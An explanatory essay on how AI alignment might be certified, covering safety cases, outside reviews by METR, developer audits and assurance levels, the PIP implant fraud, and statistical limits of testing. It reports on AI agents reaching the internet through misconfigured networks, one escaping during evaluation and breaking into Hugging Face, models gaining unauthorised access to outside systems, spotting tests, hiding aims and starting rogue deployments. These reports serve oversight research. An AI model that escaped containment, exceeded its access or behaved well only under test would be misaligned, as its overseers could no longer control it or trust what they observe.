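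| 5. Its conduct stays the same for six months. | Continuous monitoring and monthly retests | Very long tasks, or messages from other AI systems, change what it is trying to do. |

Present evidence supports the fourth step least, because that step is a claim about what Heron would do if it believed nobody was checking, and the evidence comes mostly from situations where it was being checked. The evidence is weaker still if Heron can recognize tests. Monitoring its real work helps, but Heron may know about the monitoring too. Examiners can do the other steps fairly well with patience and access.

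OpenAI seems to share the worry. According to 日本時事新聞, the company stated in its November safety document that current research does not yet allow it to rely on alignment alone to prevent harm.

The whole case can be no more certain than its weakest sub-claim. Suppose an examiner is 60% sure of the fourth sub-claim and 99% sure of each of the other four. The chance that all five hold is then between 56% (100 minus the doubts, 40 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) and 60%. Perfect evidence for the other four would add at most four percentage points. A developer can easily produce hundreds of pages on the first two sub-claims, and a reader may find that volume reassuring.

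A change to Heron's weights, tools or job would void the case, and so would one confirmed instance of Heron knowingly hiding a fault. Discovering that test scenarios had leaked into its training data would also void the case, because Heron might have learned only the right answers to those scenarios.

The developer could also confine Heron to a secure environment and monitor everything it does. That would support a different claim, that Heron can't do much damage. A safety case for that claim could succeed even if Heron were badly misaligned, so having a safety case doesn't mean a system is aligned unless the main claim is about the system's aims.

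### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI has moved towards adopting safety cases for its own work. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

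*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the journalist 卜, describes a procedure that begins with a written case covering alignment training, containment and live monitoring. A member of another team then looks for weaknesses in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, and any one of them can veto the run. If somebody later finds a problem that may void the case, such as a new security hole, a plan to pause every affected run takes effect at once.

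The dissent report addresses an old weakness of safety cases. The people who write them often already believe the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the people who wrote its safety case had already assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for over thirty years.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, makes safety cases part of a three-stage process: research, use by staff, and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. EconoTimes reports that the company has held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, under these rules when it needed more time to meet its standards.

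The three stages rest on different evidence. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring. Once staff start using a model, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, so safety depends more on the model's alignment. Before then, OpenAI tests whether the model bypasses security restrictions, and replays records of past coding work to see how it tends to behave. This is roughly the situation in the Heron example, and the fourth sub-claim is no easier to establish here.

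Safety cases that rely on containment can also fail. On 20 September, an agent in training sent a question to an external chatbot through a misconfigured part of the network. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The incident would have invalidated any safety case with the premise "the model cannot reach the internet".

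### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

The clearest public example of outsiders checking such an argument is METR's May 2026 review of one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report. That section concerns automated research rather than alignment as such. In it, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field.

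Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, so it was not close to automating AI research. Because AI research served as an early indicator for other fields, Anthropic concluded that the risk was low in those too. The model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

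METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* finds much wrong with the survey. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero.

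At the start of the survey, Anthropic told staff that their answers would be a main input for ruling the dangerous level of capability in or out, and in the key table it asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Five people at first gave answers that implied more risk, and Anthropic asked only those five to clarify. It then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressured anyone, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also doubted that staff could judge this accurately, given its own experiments on how AI affects programmers' productivity.

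The reviewers also raised two objections that a better survey would not have fixed. First, AI might speed up research enormously without fully automating it, for instance by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. Second, Anthropic had given no explicit argument that AI research would be automated before, say, dangerous work in biology.

METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion, because it had results from its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and the public had been using the model for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone.

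So the conclusion was probably true, but the report did not support it. This matters a great deal for a regulator, because some of the best evidence for the conclusion came from releasing the model. An official who had to decide in February could not have cited months of uneventful public use. Refusing permission would have been reasonable on the evidence, though it turned out to be unnecessary. An official who approved the model would have been right by luck, and one who keeps approving models on arguments that weak will eventually approve a dangerous one.

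Anthropic seems to have taken the criticism reasonably well. METR wrote a second version of the review to reflect corrections it expected Anthropic to make, including to the miscounted answer. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but didn't use it, and it made no redactions. METR wants to limit that right to redactions in future.

Anthropic has also published arguments that are closer to alignment. In a pilot report on its models as of summer 2025, it put the risk that misaligned actions by those models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". It wrote a similar report on sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR read an unredacted copy and, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, judged that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly.

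### Licensing before release

Anthropic chose to publish its reports, and OpenAI can rewrite its own rules. Supporters of licensing want a public authority, rather than the developer, to decide whether a model can be released. In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to a US Senate committee that an agency license the most powerful models. The Sanders and Casar bill would require official approval for each release.

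OpenAI's current proposal is somewhat milder. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls on Congress to pass mandatory safety rules for the handful of companies that build the most capable models, with common tests and independent assessment. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that the request includes "pre-deployment evaluation gates". Lehane also endorsed two California bills that would help create independent assessors. SB 813 would set up a process for designating qualified independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet independence standards. The state legislature had passed both bills by 9 September.

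A licence required only at release comes late. OpenAI had no plans to release the research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in, so no release authority would have examined it. Requiring a licence before staff could use the model would also have missed it, because it escaped during an evaluation. OpenAI's guidelines call for a safety case before the training run continues, which is early enough. But the earlier the licence, the more it depends on a judgement about alignment science as a whole, because the examiner has only an unfinished system to assess.

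### Certificates that lapse

Critics object that a certificate for an AI system goes out of date almost immediately. Developers retrain models, connect them to new tools and give them new tasks, and any of these changes can alter how a system behaves. METR's review took more than seven weeks, from 6 March to 27 April, and does not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had by then.

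Conclusions can also change quickly. The Next Web reports that Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings "very low" in February 2026 and "low" in August. The August report covers events only up to 15 July, and nobody had requested an outside review of it when the blogger thezvi wrote the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Supporters reply that certificates are supposed to lapse. A car that passed its annual inspection last year needs another this year, but that doesn't make inspections pointless. The certificate, they say, should state its limits so that everyone knows when it no longer applies. OpenAI's plan to pause training when a new finding may void a safety case works this way. Its governance framework also requires the company to reassess its reports on models at least every six months and revise them when a model's capabilities or integrations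 change, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

A well-built safety case also saves work at renewal. If the developer gives Heron a new tool, examiners need to check what Heron can now access and whether the tests cover it, but they can keep some of their earlier evidence. The case saves less work after retraining. An engineer who replaces an aircraft's seats can be confident that the engines will run as before, but nobody can yet be as confident about which of a model's habits will survive retraining. Examiners therefore probably have to redo most of the case each time a model is retrained, and developers may replace models faster than examiners can redo the case.

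### The missing pass mark

An examiner also needs to know how much risk is too much, and there is no agreed figure for AI. Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. AI companies use words such as "low" and "very low", which have no agreed numerical meaning. Blockport reports that OpenAI counts a risk as systemic if a single incident could foreseeably kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. This definition sets how severe a disaster must be to count, but not how improbable it must be for the system to pass.

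The gap affects the evidence that companies collect. Anthropic's survey grouped together all probabilities below 50%, which it might not have done if Anthropic had needed to show that the probability was below a stated limit. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%". OpenAI's latest proposal, for limits that all leading companies would share, also does not specify the threshold or how to pass, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

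One reply is that regulators in other fields manage without a single number. British safety law, for example, generally requires employers to reduce a risk until reducing it further would cost far more than it was worth. An examiner of AI systems could similarly ask what else the developer could have done and why it didn't do it.

This standard works only when someone can estimate how much a precaution would help. That is easy for a guard rail but mostly guesswork for another month of alignment training, and developers in a race have a strong incentive to guess that the benefit is small. The standard would still work in easy cases. For example, a developer should fail it on any reading if it could have replayed its own coding records for a few thousand dollars before giving a model access to its source code, but did not.

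## The view that the developer must be judged as well as the system

Two developers could submit identical models for certification and still pose very different dangers. One guards the model's weights closely, logs what AI agents do inside the company, and lets its safety staff stop a launch. The other keeps the weights on a badly protected server and has given a more capable, unreleased model unrestricted access to the company's source code. An examiner who saw only the submitted model would have to give both the same verdict. Some people therefore want to judge the developer as well as the system. They argue that the danger depends on the model, its tools and users, and the company's security and management.

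The argument is strongest for systems that a company uses only internally, such as the OpenAI research model that broke into Hugging Face, because these never face a release test. An internal agent may also have access to things that no customer's copy could reach, such as the code that trains its successor or the software that monitors it. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and that many decisions about safeguards and deployment thresholds are made inside those firms. It concludes that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Getting firmer assurance requires examining the firm as well as its systems.

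### Safety outside the model

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that nobody can settle most safety questions by looking at a model alone. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email is an ordinary email that asks someone to click on a link before a deadline. The malicious part is the web page behind the link. The model never sees that page, so it could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Similarly, a propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences against misuse outside the model, for example in email scanners.

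They say their claim is mainly about misuse and applies less strongly to accidents, and they don't regard work on aligning models as useless. They also accept that a model should refuse to produce some content, such as child sexual abuse material, whatever the context. In a reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, Cullen O'Keefe argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements don't help anyone choose between them.

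The argument is weaker still when the subject is alignment. A model that a user tricks into writing a phishing email doesn't have the wrong aims, but a model that is secretly trying to disable its monitoring does, whoever runs it. A badly managed company may be more likely to produce a model with the wrong aims, and less likely to notice, but an examiner who wants to know the model's aims still has to study the model. In the phishing example, a verdict on the developer also wouldn't cover the email scanner, which belongs to somebody else.

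The UN panel takes a position in between. It insists that examiners evaluate the system as people deploy it, with its tools, users and working environment, and warns that tests of a single agent cannot detect dangers that arise when several agents interact. This is still a verdict on the system, though a demanding one. But when an agent works inside an AI company, its environment is the company, including its servers, its access rules and the staff who are supposed to read the alerts. An examiner who followed the panel's advice would therefore also judge a good part of the developer.

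### A sound part and an unsound whole

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the fullest proposal for judging developers. Independent auditors with secure access to confidential information would verify leading AI companies' safety and security claims and compare the companies' practices with relevant standards. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and would presumably gain from such a regime, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

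The central idea is the "abstraction error", which means examining a part and treating the result as if it settled the risk of the whole. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor examines the best-known product and misses a riskier system, such as an internal research model or a version with looser safeguards built for one customer.
- The auditor tests one configuration, and the company later connects the model to a new tool or relaxes a filter.
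- Each component passes by itself, but the combination is dangerous. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still contribute to harm when other software links many of its actions together.
- The public product is secure, but the place where the company stores the model's weights is not. A thief could run the stolen model without any of the safeguards the auditor tested.

In all of these cases the auditor's finding may be perfectly accurate, and the mistake comes when somebody uses it to judge the company.

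To avoid such mistakes, the lead auditor would look at the company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. An auditor who knows how much computing power the company has, and how it used it, may notice a training run that nobody mentioned. Governance matters partly because it affects how much to trust everything else. For example, a risk assessment deserves less weight if the person who wrote it would have lost a bonus by delaying the launch.

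An audit of this kind covers more than alignment. Brundage and colleagues include deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour (where they place misalignment), information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. A developer could fail on security even if all its systems were aligned. It could also get a good overall verdict despite having one badly misaligned system, if the auditor weighted the parts poorly. No standard way to combine the parts exists yet. Brundage and colleagues call for research on one, which might be a safety case for a whole organisation.

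### The AI Assurance Levels

Audits differ greatly in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The dates in the table are their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | What auditors examine | What they take on trust | Example of what they may conclude | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system over a few weeks or months, with some internal documents about it | Most of what the company tells them, including how it trained the system | They found no evidence in three weeks that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. | Already |
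| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practice over several months, with internal safety cases, samples of logs and staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them | The company's own capability tests give the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure for this system. | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Potentially everything, over several years, with full access to models and continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
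| AAL-4, very high | Everything at level 3, plus tests of the hardware for tampering, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Very little, such as the soundness of well-studied cryptography | The company has kept to agreed limits, even if it was trying to cheat. | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice, and count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among its first examples. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons.

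The lower and higher levels differ most in how they deal with dishonesty. An auditor at the first two levels may well catch mistakes and sloppy work but is much less likely to catch fraud. Even at AAL-3, a reader who thinks the company would exploit any chance to cheat shouldn't rely on the result when the stakes are very high. AAL-4 is for situations where nobody can safely assume good faith, such as checking whether the United States and China are both keeping an agreement on AI safety.

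Money is probably a smaller obstacle than finding the tools and trained people needed for the higher audit levels. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million a year. The UN panel puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $47 billion and OpenAI's at $25 billion.

The example conclusions are about what a system can do or whether a company did what it promised, and none is that a system is aligned. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that even an AAL-3 audit would not rule out unknown weaknesses in the best available alignment techniques. If every developer used the same flawed method, auditors could confirm that a company had applied it conscientiously to every model and still not know whether any of those models had the right aims. A verdict on a developer therefore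 depends on the state of alignment science, much as a verdict on a system does.

### METR's pilot with four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) comes closest to a working example. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also shared confidential information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was going. The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March.

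METR investigated whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would stop them). METR then wrote a private report for each company and one public report on all four. It judged that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment at that time, but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

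This conclusion depends on what else the company was running and who was watching, so a test of any one released model could not have supported it. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR argues that periodic assessments of companies look much more promising for judging the risk of misalignment than the usual assessment of a single model when it goes on sale. METR also says that the breadth of its work and the depth of its access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

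METR acknowledges that the pilot was not designed to hold anyone robustly to account. Before approving the use of its confidential information, a company could withdraw without anyone disclosing that it had taken part. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company joined, disliked what METR was finding and withdrew. The companies could also redact or anonymise any confidential information about themselves, and METR noted these changes only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

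The companies received a draft a week before publication, but METR did not ask for their approval. This was better than the veto Anthropic had over METR's review of its research-automation argument. But METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR says that it depends on good working relationships with them, and that this affected the terms of the pilot and smaller decisions.

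These concessions probably did little damage to the general finding, which METR says it stands by. They matter more for anyone hoping for a public verdict on individual developers. METR assessed four developers but published only one judgement on the group. A bank choosing between two of these companies as a supplier can't learn from the report which of them monitors its agents better, and the weakest of the four can avoid being identified.

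The pilot seems to fall between the first two levels of the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose. METR examined company practice, as an AAL-2 auditor would, but the evidence included the companies' own statements that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026 and wants clearer disclosure rules for future assessments.

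### The PIP breast implants

Medical devices are a harsh test of the idea that judging the maker protects the public. European rules required the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which made silicone breast implants, to get approval from a "notified body", a private certifier designated by a government. PIP chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland.

According to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment from France's highest civil court, TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. It also examined the design of the implants and certified it in 2004 and 2009. The design file named a particular medical gel, but from October 2002 PIP filled many of the implants with a different, unapproved one. TÜV Rheinland inspected PIP 13 times between 1997 and January 2010 without finding a breach, as Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses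 PIP* reports, and PIP sold nearly a million implants between 2001 and 2010. The French health agency uncovered the fraud when it inspected the factory in March 2010.

The certifier had thus approved both PIP's management and its implant design. Individual implants had no equivalent of the airworthiness certificate that each American aircraft needs, and the certifier could grant its approvals without anyone opening an implant and analysing the gel.

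PIP's paperwork still showed that in 2004 the company bought none of the approved gel but made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. PIP had deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its database, but it hadn't falsified the figures for the approved one. The Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, because the mismatch between purchases and production should have prompted a surprise visit. A visit would have exposed the fraud, since staff hid the unapproved gel only when they heard that an audit was coming. A call to the gel's supplier would have been enough to confirm the suspicion. However, the court overturned the order for damages because the appeal court had counted the harm from April 2001, before the fraud began.

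TÜV Rheinland saw its job differently. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), it points out that the rules required it to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test finished products. It adds that the criminal courts had recognised it as a victim of the fraud. It had also argued in court that the comparison was harder than it looked, because an auditor would have had to pick out one gel among many raw materials and account for existing stock and cancelled orders.

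This is partly right, since frauds look more obvious afterwards. But IAEA inspectors routinely do much the same calculation when they compare a plant's records of nuclear material with what is actually there. The equivalent for AI is to compare a company's computing power with the training runs and services it has declared. An AAL-2 auditor would also check that the company is running the same models the auditor tested, which is roughly the check nobody made on PIP's gel.

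### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The closest AI equivalent of PIP's quality approval is a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. The standard sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning an organisation's policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews for the AI it builds or uses. The certificate means that an auditor found that these arrangements met the standard within a stated scope, but it is not a finding about how any particular model behaves.

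The standard belongs to the same family as ISO 9001, on quality management, and ISO 13485, on medical devices. TÜV Rheinland cited both in its defence, arguing that the professional standards required only periodic audits and sampling unless the certifier knew of signs that something was wrong. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) had similarly held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records, but had to act on evidence that a device might not comply.

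An AI certificate could be misleading without any fraud. Suppose a developer assesses the risk that its model has hidden aims, records honestly that no available test can rule this out, appoints someone to follow the research, and reviews the matter every six months. An auditor might reasonably approve this as good management, even though the model could still have hidden aims. A laboratory could detect the fault in PIP's implants, but there is no equally dependable test for hidden aims.

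It is also unclear how much good management improves AI systems in general. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed an assessment that covers both how an organisation builds an AI system and how well the system works. They tried it on a company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help. They describe process and outcome as "complementary but incomplete signals" of quality, but do not try to show that one causes the other, which they note would take long studies across many fields. They also class ISO/IEC 42001 with guidance that organisations mainly use to govern themselves.

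The certificate may still have some value. Anthropic's weapons filters were off for nearly a year on its contractors' platforms, and an auditor might have found the gap by asking who was responsible for checking that the filters ran on every platform. Management standards are good at preventing this sort of failure. But a model's honesty is too much for a buyer to infer from the certificate.

### The defenders' reply

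Defenders of developer verdicts can fairly answer that the audit in the PIP case failed because it was too shallow. Later rules and rulings moved toward requiring deeper audits. *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017) reports that the case heavily influenced the revision of Europe's medical device rules. Those rules now require notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test samples. French courts held in 2024 that a certifier could be liable for failing to make surprise inspections, or inspections prompted by the facts, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026).

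They can also reply that product tests need to be backed by checks on the company. If TÜV Rheinland had asked PIP for a few implants to analyse, PIP could have sent good ones. An examiner of AI systems has the same problem, because the developer supplies the model. Somebody has to confirm that staff and customers use that model, and that the developer doesn't have a more dangerous one elsewhere. This is probably the best reason to want both verdicts, and it would hold even if examiners had a perfect test for alignment.

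Independence is harder to secure. Only a handful of companies are frontier developers, so an auditor that offends one may lose much of its market, and METR's caution shows that even a non-profit feels the pressure. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron, the energy company whose auditors missed or tolerated a huge accounting fraud, as a warning about auditors who depend on a few large clients. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit, and an oversight body to read the full reports and inspect the audit itself.

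A good reputation can also lead to weaker checks. American aviation law lets approved manufacturers obtain certificates for their aircraft with less inspection, which is sensible if the approval is deserved. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a case where regulators deferred too much to a manufacturer and commercial pressure overrode safety. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI developer with a favourable verdict could make a similar argument for lighter testing of its next model. A regulator could reasonably accept that argument for paperwork the auditors had already checked, but not for tests of the new model's goals.

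## How much testing can show about one system

Even if a new model passes every test of its goals, its failure rate could still be fairly high, and it could be higher still if the model can tell when someone is testing it.

### The limit on a clean record

The equation that gave the 14% limit for a method with 20 aligned systems, (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, also works for a single system. Here *p* is the fraction of its uses in which the system fails, and *n* is the number of independent trials it has passed. Each trial is only one use of the system, so an examiner can run far more than 20.

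For large *n*, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Taking natural logarithms of both sides of the equation gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *np* is about 3.

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the highest failure rate that still fits the record is 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion uses would produce 300,000 failures. The true rate may be zero, but the trials can't establish that. A system that fails on average once in 10,000 uses would pass the same test 37% of the time and then fail about 100,000 times in a billion uses.

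The developer of Heron 2.1, the invented coding assistant, claims that for six months it won't knowingly work against the company. Staff might run 250,000 sessions with it in that time. After 10,000 clean test sessions, the limit would still allow for 75 sessions of deliberate sabotage. The examiners would need about 15 million clean sessions to bring the limit on the chance of even one such session down to 5%.

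These figures also assume that the examiners notice every failure. If their graders catch only half, the limit doubles. A recorded failure is much easier to interpret than an absence of failures, since one clear case refutes a claim that the system never fails in that way.

### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical testing cannot measure reliability at the level required of software on which lives depend. The targets for such software allow a failure probability of between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a program fails less than once in a billion hours would take 3 billion hours of running without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for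 one copy, or 34 years for 10,000 copies running side by side.

They also examined two ways around the problem. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the record of failures as programmers find and fix bugs, but they still need far too much testing. The other approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that one can still work when another fails. If two versions each fail once in 30,000 uses, and their failures are unrelated, both will fail together only once in 900 million. Testers could check each version with about 90,000 trials. But they would also have to show that the failures are unrelated by measuring how often both versions fail at once, which again takes billions of trials.

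AI developers face the same difficulty when they use one model to monitor another. Models trained on similar data may well have the same blind spots, so multiplying their error rates could understate the chance that both fail at once.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, added that engineers might meet such a target and still be unable to demonstrate it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that a requirement for some safety-critical systems to fail less than once in a billion hours prompted the earlier paper. Official standards now partly reflect their point. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but recognises that such testing can almost never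 demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Regulators approve aircraft software mainly by checking how engineers specified, wrote and reviewed it.

AI has one advantage here, at least for short trials. A conversation with a chatbot takes about a minute, and a developer can run a million copies at once, so a rich company could run a billion such trials. Long tasks are harder to test. If a system works alone for a day at a time, a billion trials amount to almost three million years of work, and somebody has to check all of it for subtle sabotage.

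### Forecasting rare failures

A clean record can contain near misses, which the 3/*n* rule doesn't count. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these near misses in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model's answers to the same query vary, so a query that gets a safe answer on the first try might get a dangerous one on the five-hundredth. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query gets a bad answer its "elicitation probability". They estimate it by sampling many answers to the query, or by calculating how likely the model is to produce one particular bad answer.

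Much of the danger comes from the few worst queries, and a large deployment will contain worse ones than a small test did. The method converts each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and assumes that among the worst queries this score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. It fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to larger numbers of queries.

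The effect is easier to see if we write the worst query's chance of a bad answer as 1 in 10^*k*. Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, *k* shrinks by the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is two-thirds:

| Number of queries | *k* | Chance that the worst query gets a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
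| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

A developer who sent each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But the forecast implies that a deployment a hundred times larger will probably include a query that produces the unwanted behavior about once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tried this on several Claude models, using requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, they came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all their sample sizes, they came that close 72% of the time. The forecasts of the worst query were too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous error because it reassures the developer. Forecasts from a simpler statistical method were too low 72% of the time.

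They also ran a test closer to alignment. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer would gain it power, keep it running or copy its weights elsewhere. In the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the small sample had made the bad answer more likely than not, the forecast of that answer's highest probability was off by 14 percentage points on average. Such forecasts are useful but fairly rough, and a model's quiz answers may not match what it does in open-ended work.

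The largest deployment Jones and colleagues simulated was a thousand times the size of the test, whereas popular models answer billions of queries a day. The researchers expect the trend to continue to that scale, but nobody has the data to check. The forecasts also depend heavily on ten data points, so an unlucky sample can make them inaccurate.

### Tests that differ from use

Both the 3/*n* limit and the forecasts assume that test queries resemble those the system will get in use. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and note that attackers may adapt their queries and that users may use a model for new tasks. If the assumption fails, either calculation can be wrong by any amount.

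An assistant might obey any instruction hidden in a scanned document. If one customer use in a thousand includes a document with a hidden instruction and the tests never do, the assistant will pass 10,000 tests, or 10 million, and then fail a million times in a billion uses. That failure rate is more than three times the supposed limit after 10,000 trials. More trials of the same kind would lower the calculated limit without changing the real rate.

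Even with real records, it can be hard to choose what to count. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems in four cases. It found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts of hacking evaluations in which a model might have had internet access. After finding a fourth, it scanned roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as serious. Three cases in 141,000 transcripts is about 1 in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million. The first figure is closer to the risk of giving a model a hacking task with an open connection, and the second mostly reflects how many transcripts of other kinds the company searched. Neither is the rate for a customer who uses the model for something else.

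Examiners can narrow this gap by drawing their tests from records of real use, as OpenAI does when it replays past coding work. But replays can't cover a job that nobody has given the system before, and they help less if the system recognises the replay and behaves differently as a result.

### Models that recognise tests

A clean test record is less informative if the system can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a system recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well when it does. Then only 1,000 of 10,000 trials are evidence of how it behaves outside tests, so the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. If it recognises every test, the record sets no limit. The examiner would also need to know which trials the system recognised, and would have to assume that the others were otherwise typical.

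Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that no amount of behavioural testing can show that a hidden aim is absent, because a model that hides a property during evaluation leaves the same record as a model that never had it. They accept that behavioural tests are often good enough for narrower claims, such as that a system has a certain ability or stays within a stated level of bias. Their argument applies most strongly to certifying alignment, because alignment includes a system's aims. It doesn't show that any particular model is hiding something. A model too weak to recognise tests or plan around them could hardly hide anything, though fewer models are that weak each year.

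The most detailed recent measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI through 100 simulated hacking challenges. They searched the models' written reasoning for suspicion that the surroundings were simulated or that the exercise was a test of the model's alignment.

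A test can overstate the danger if the model behaves worse because it thinks no real people are involved, or understate the danger if the model behaves better because it suspects its alignment is being tested.

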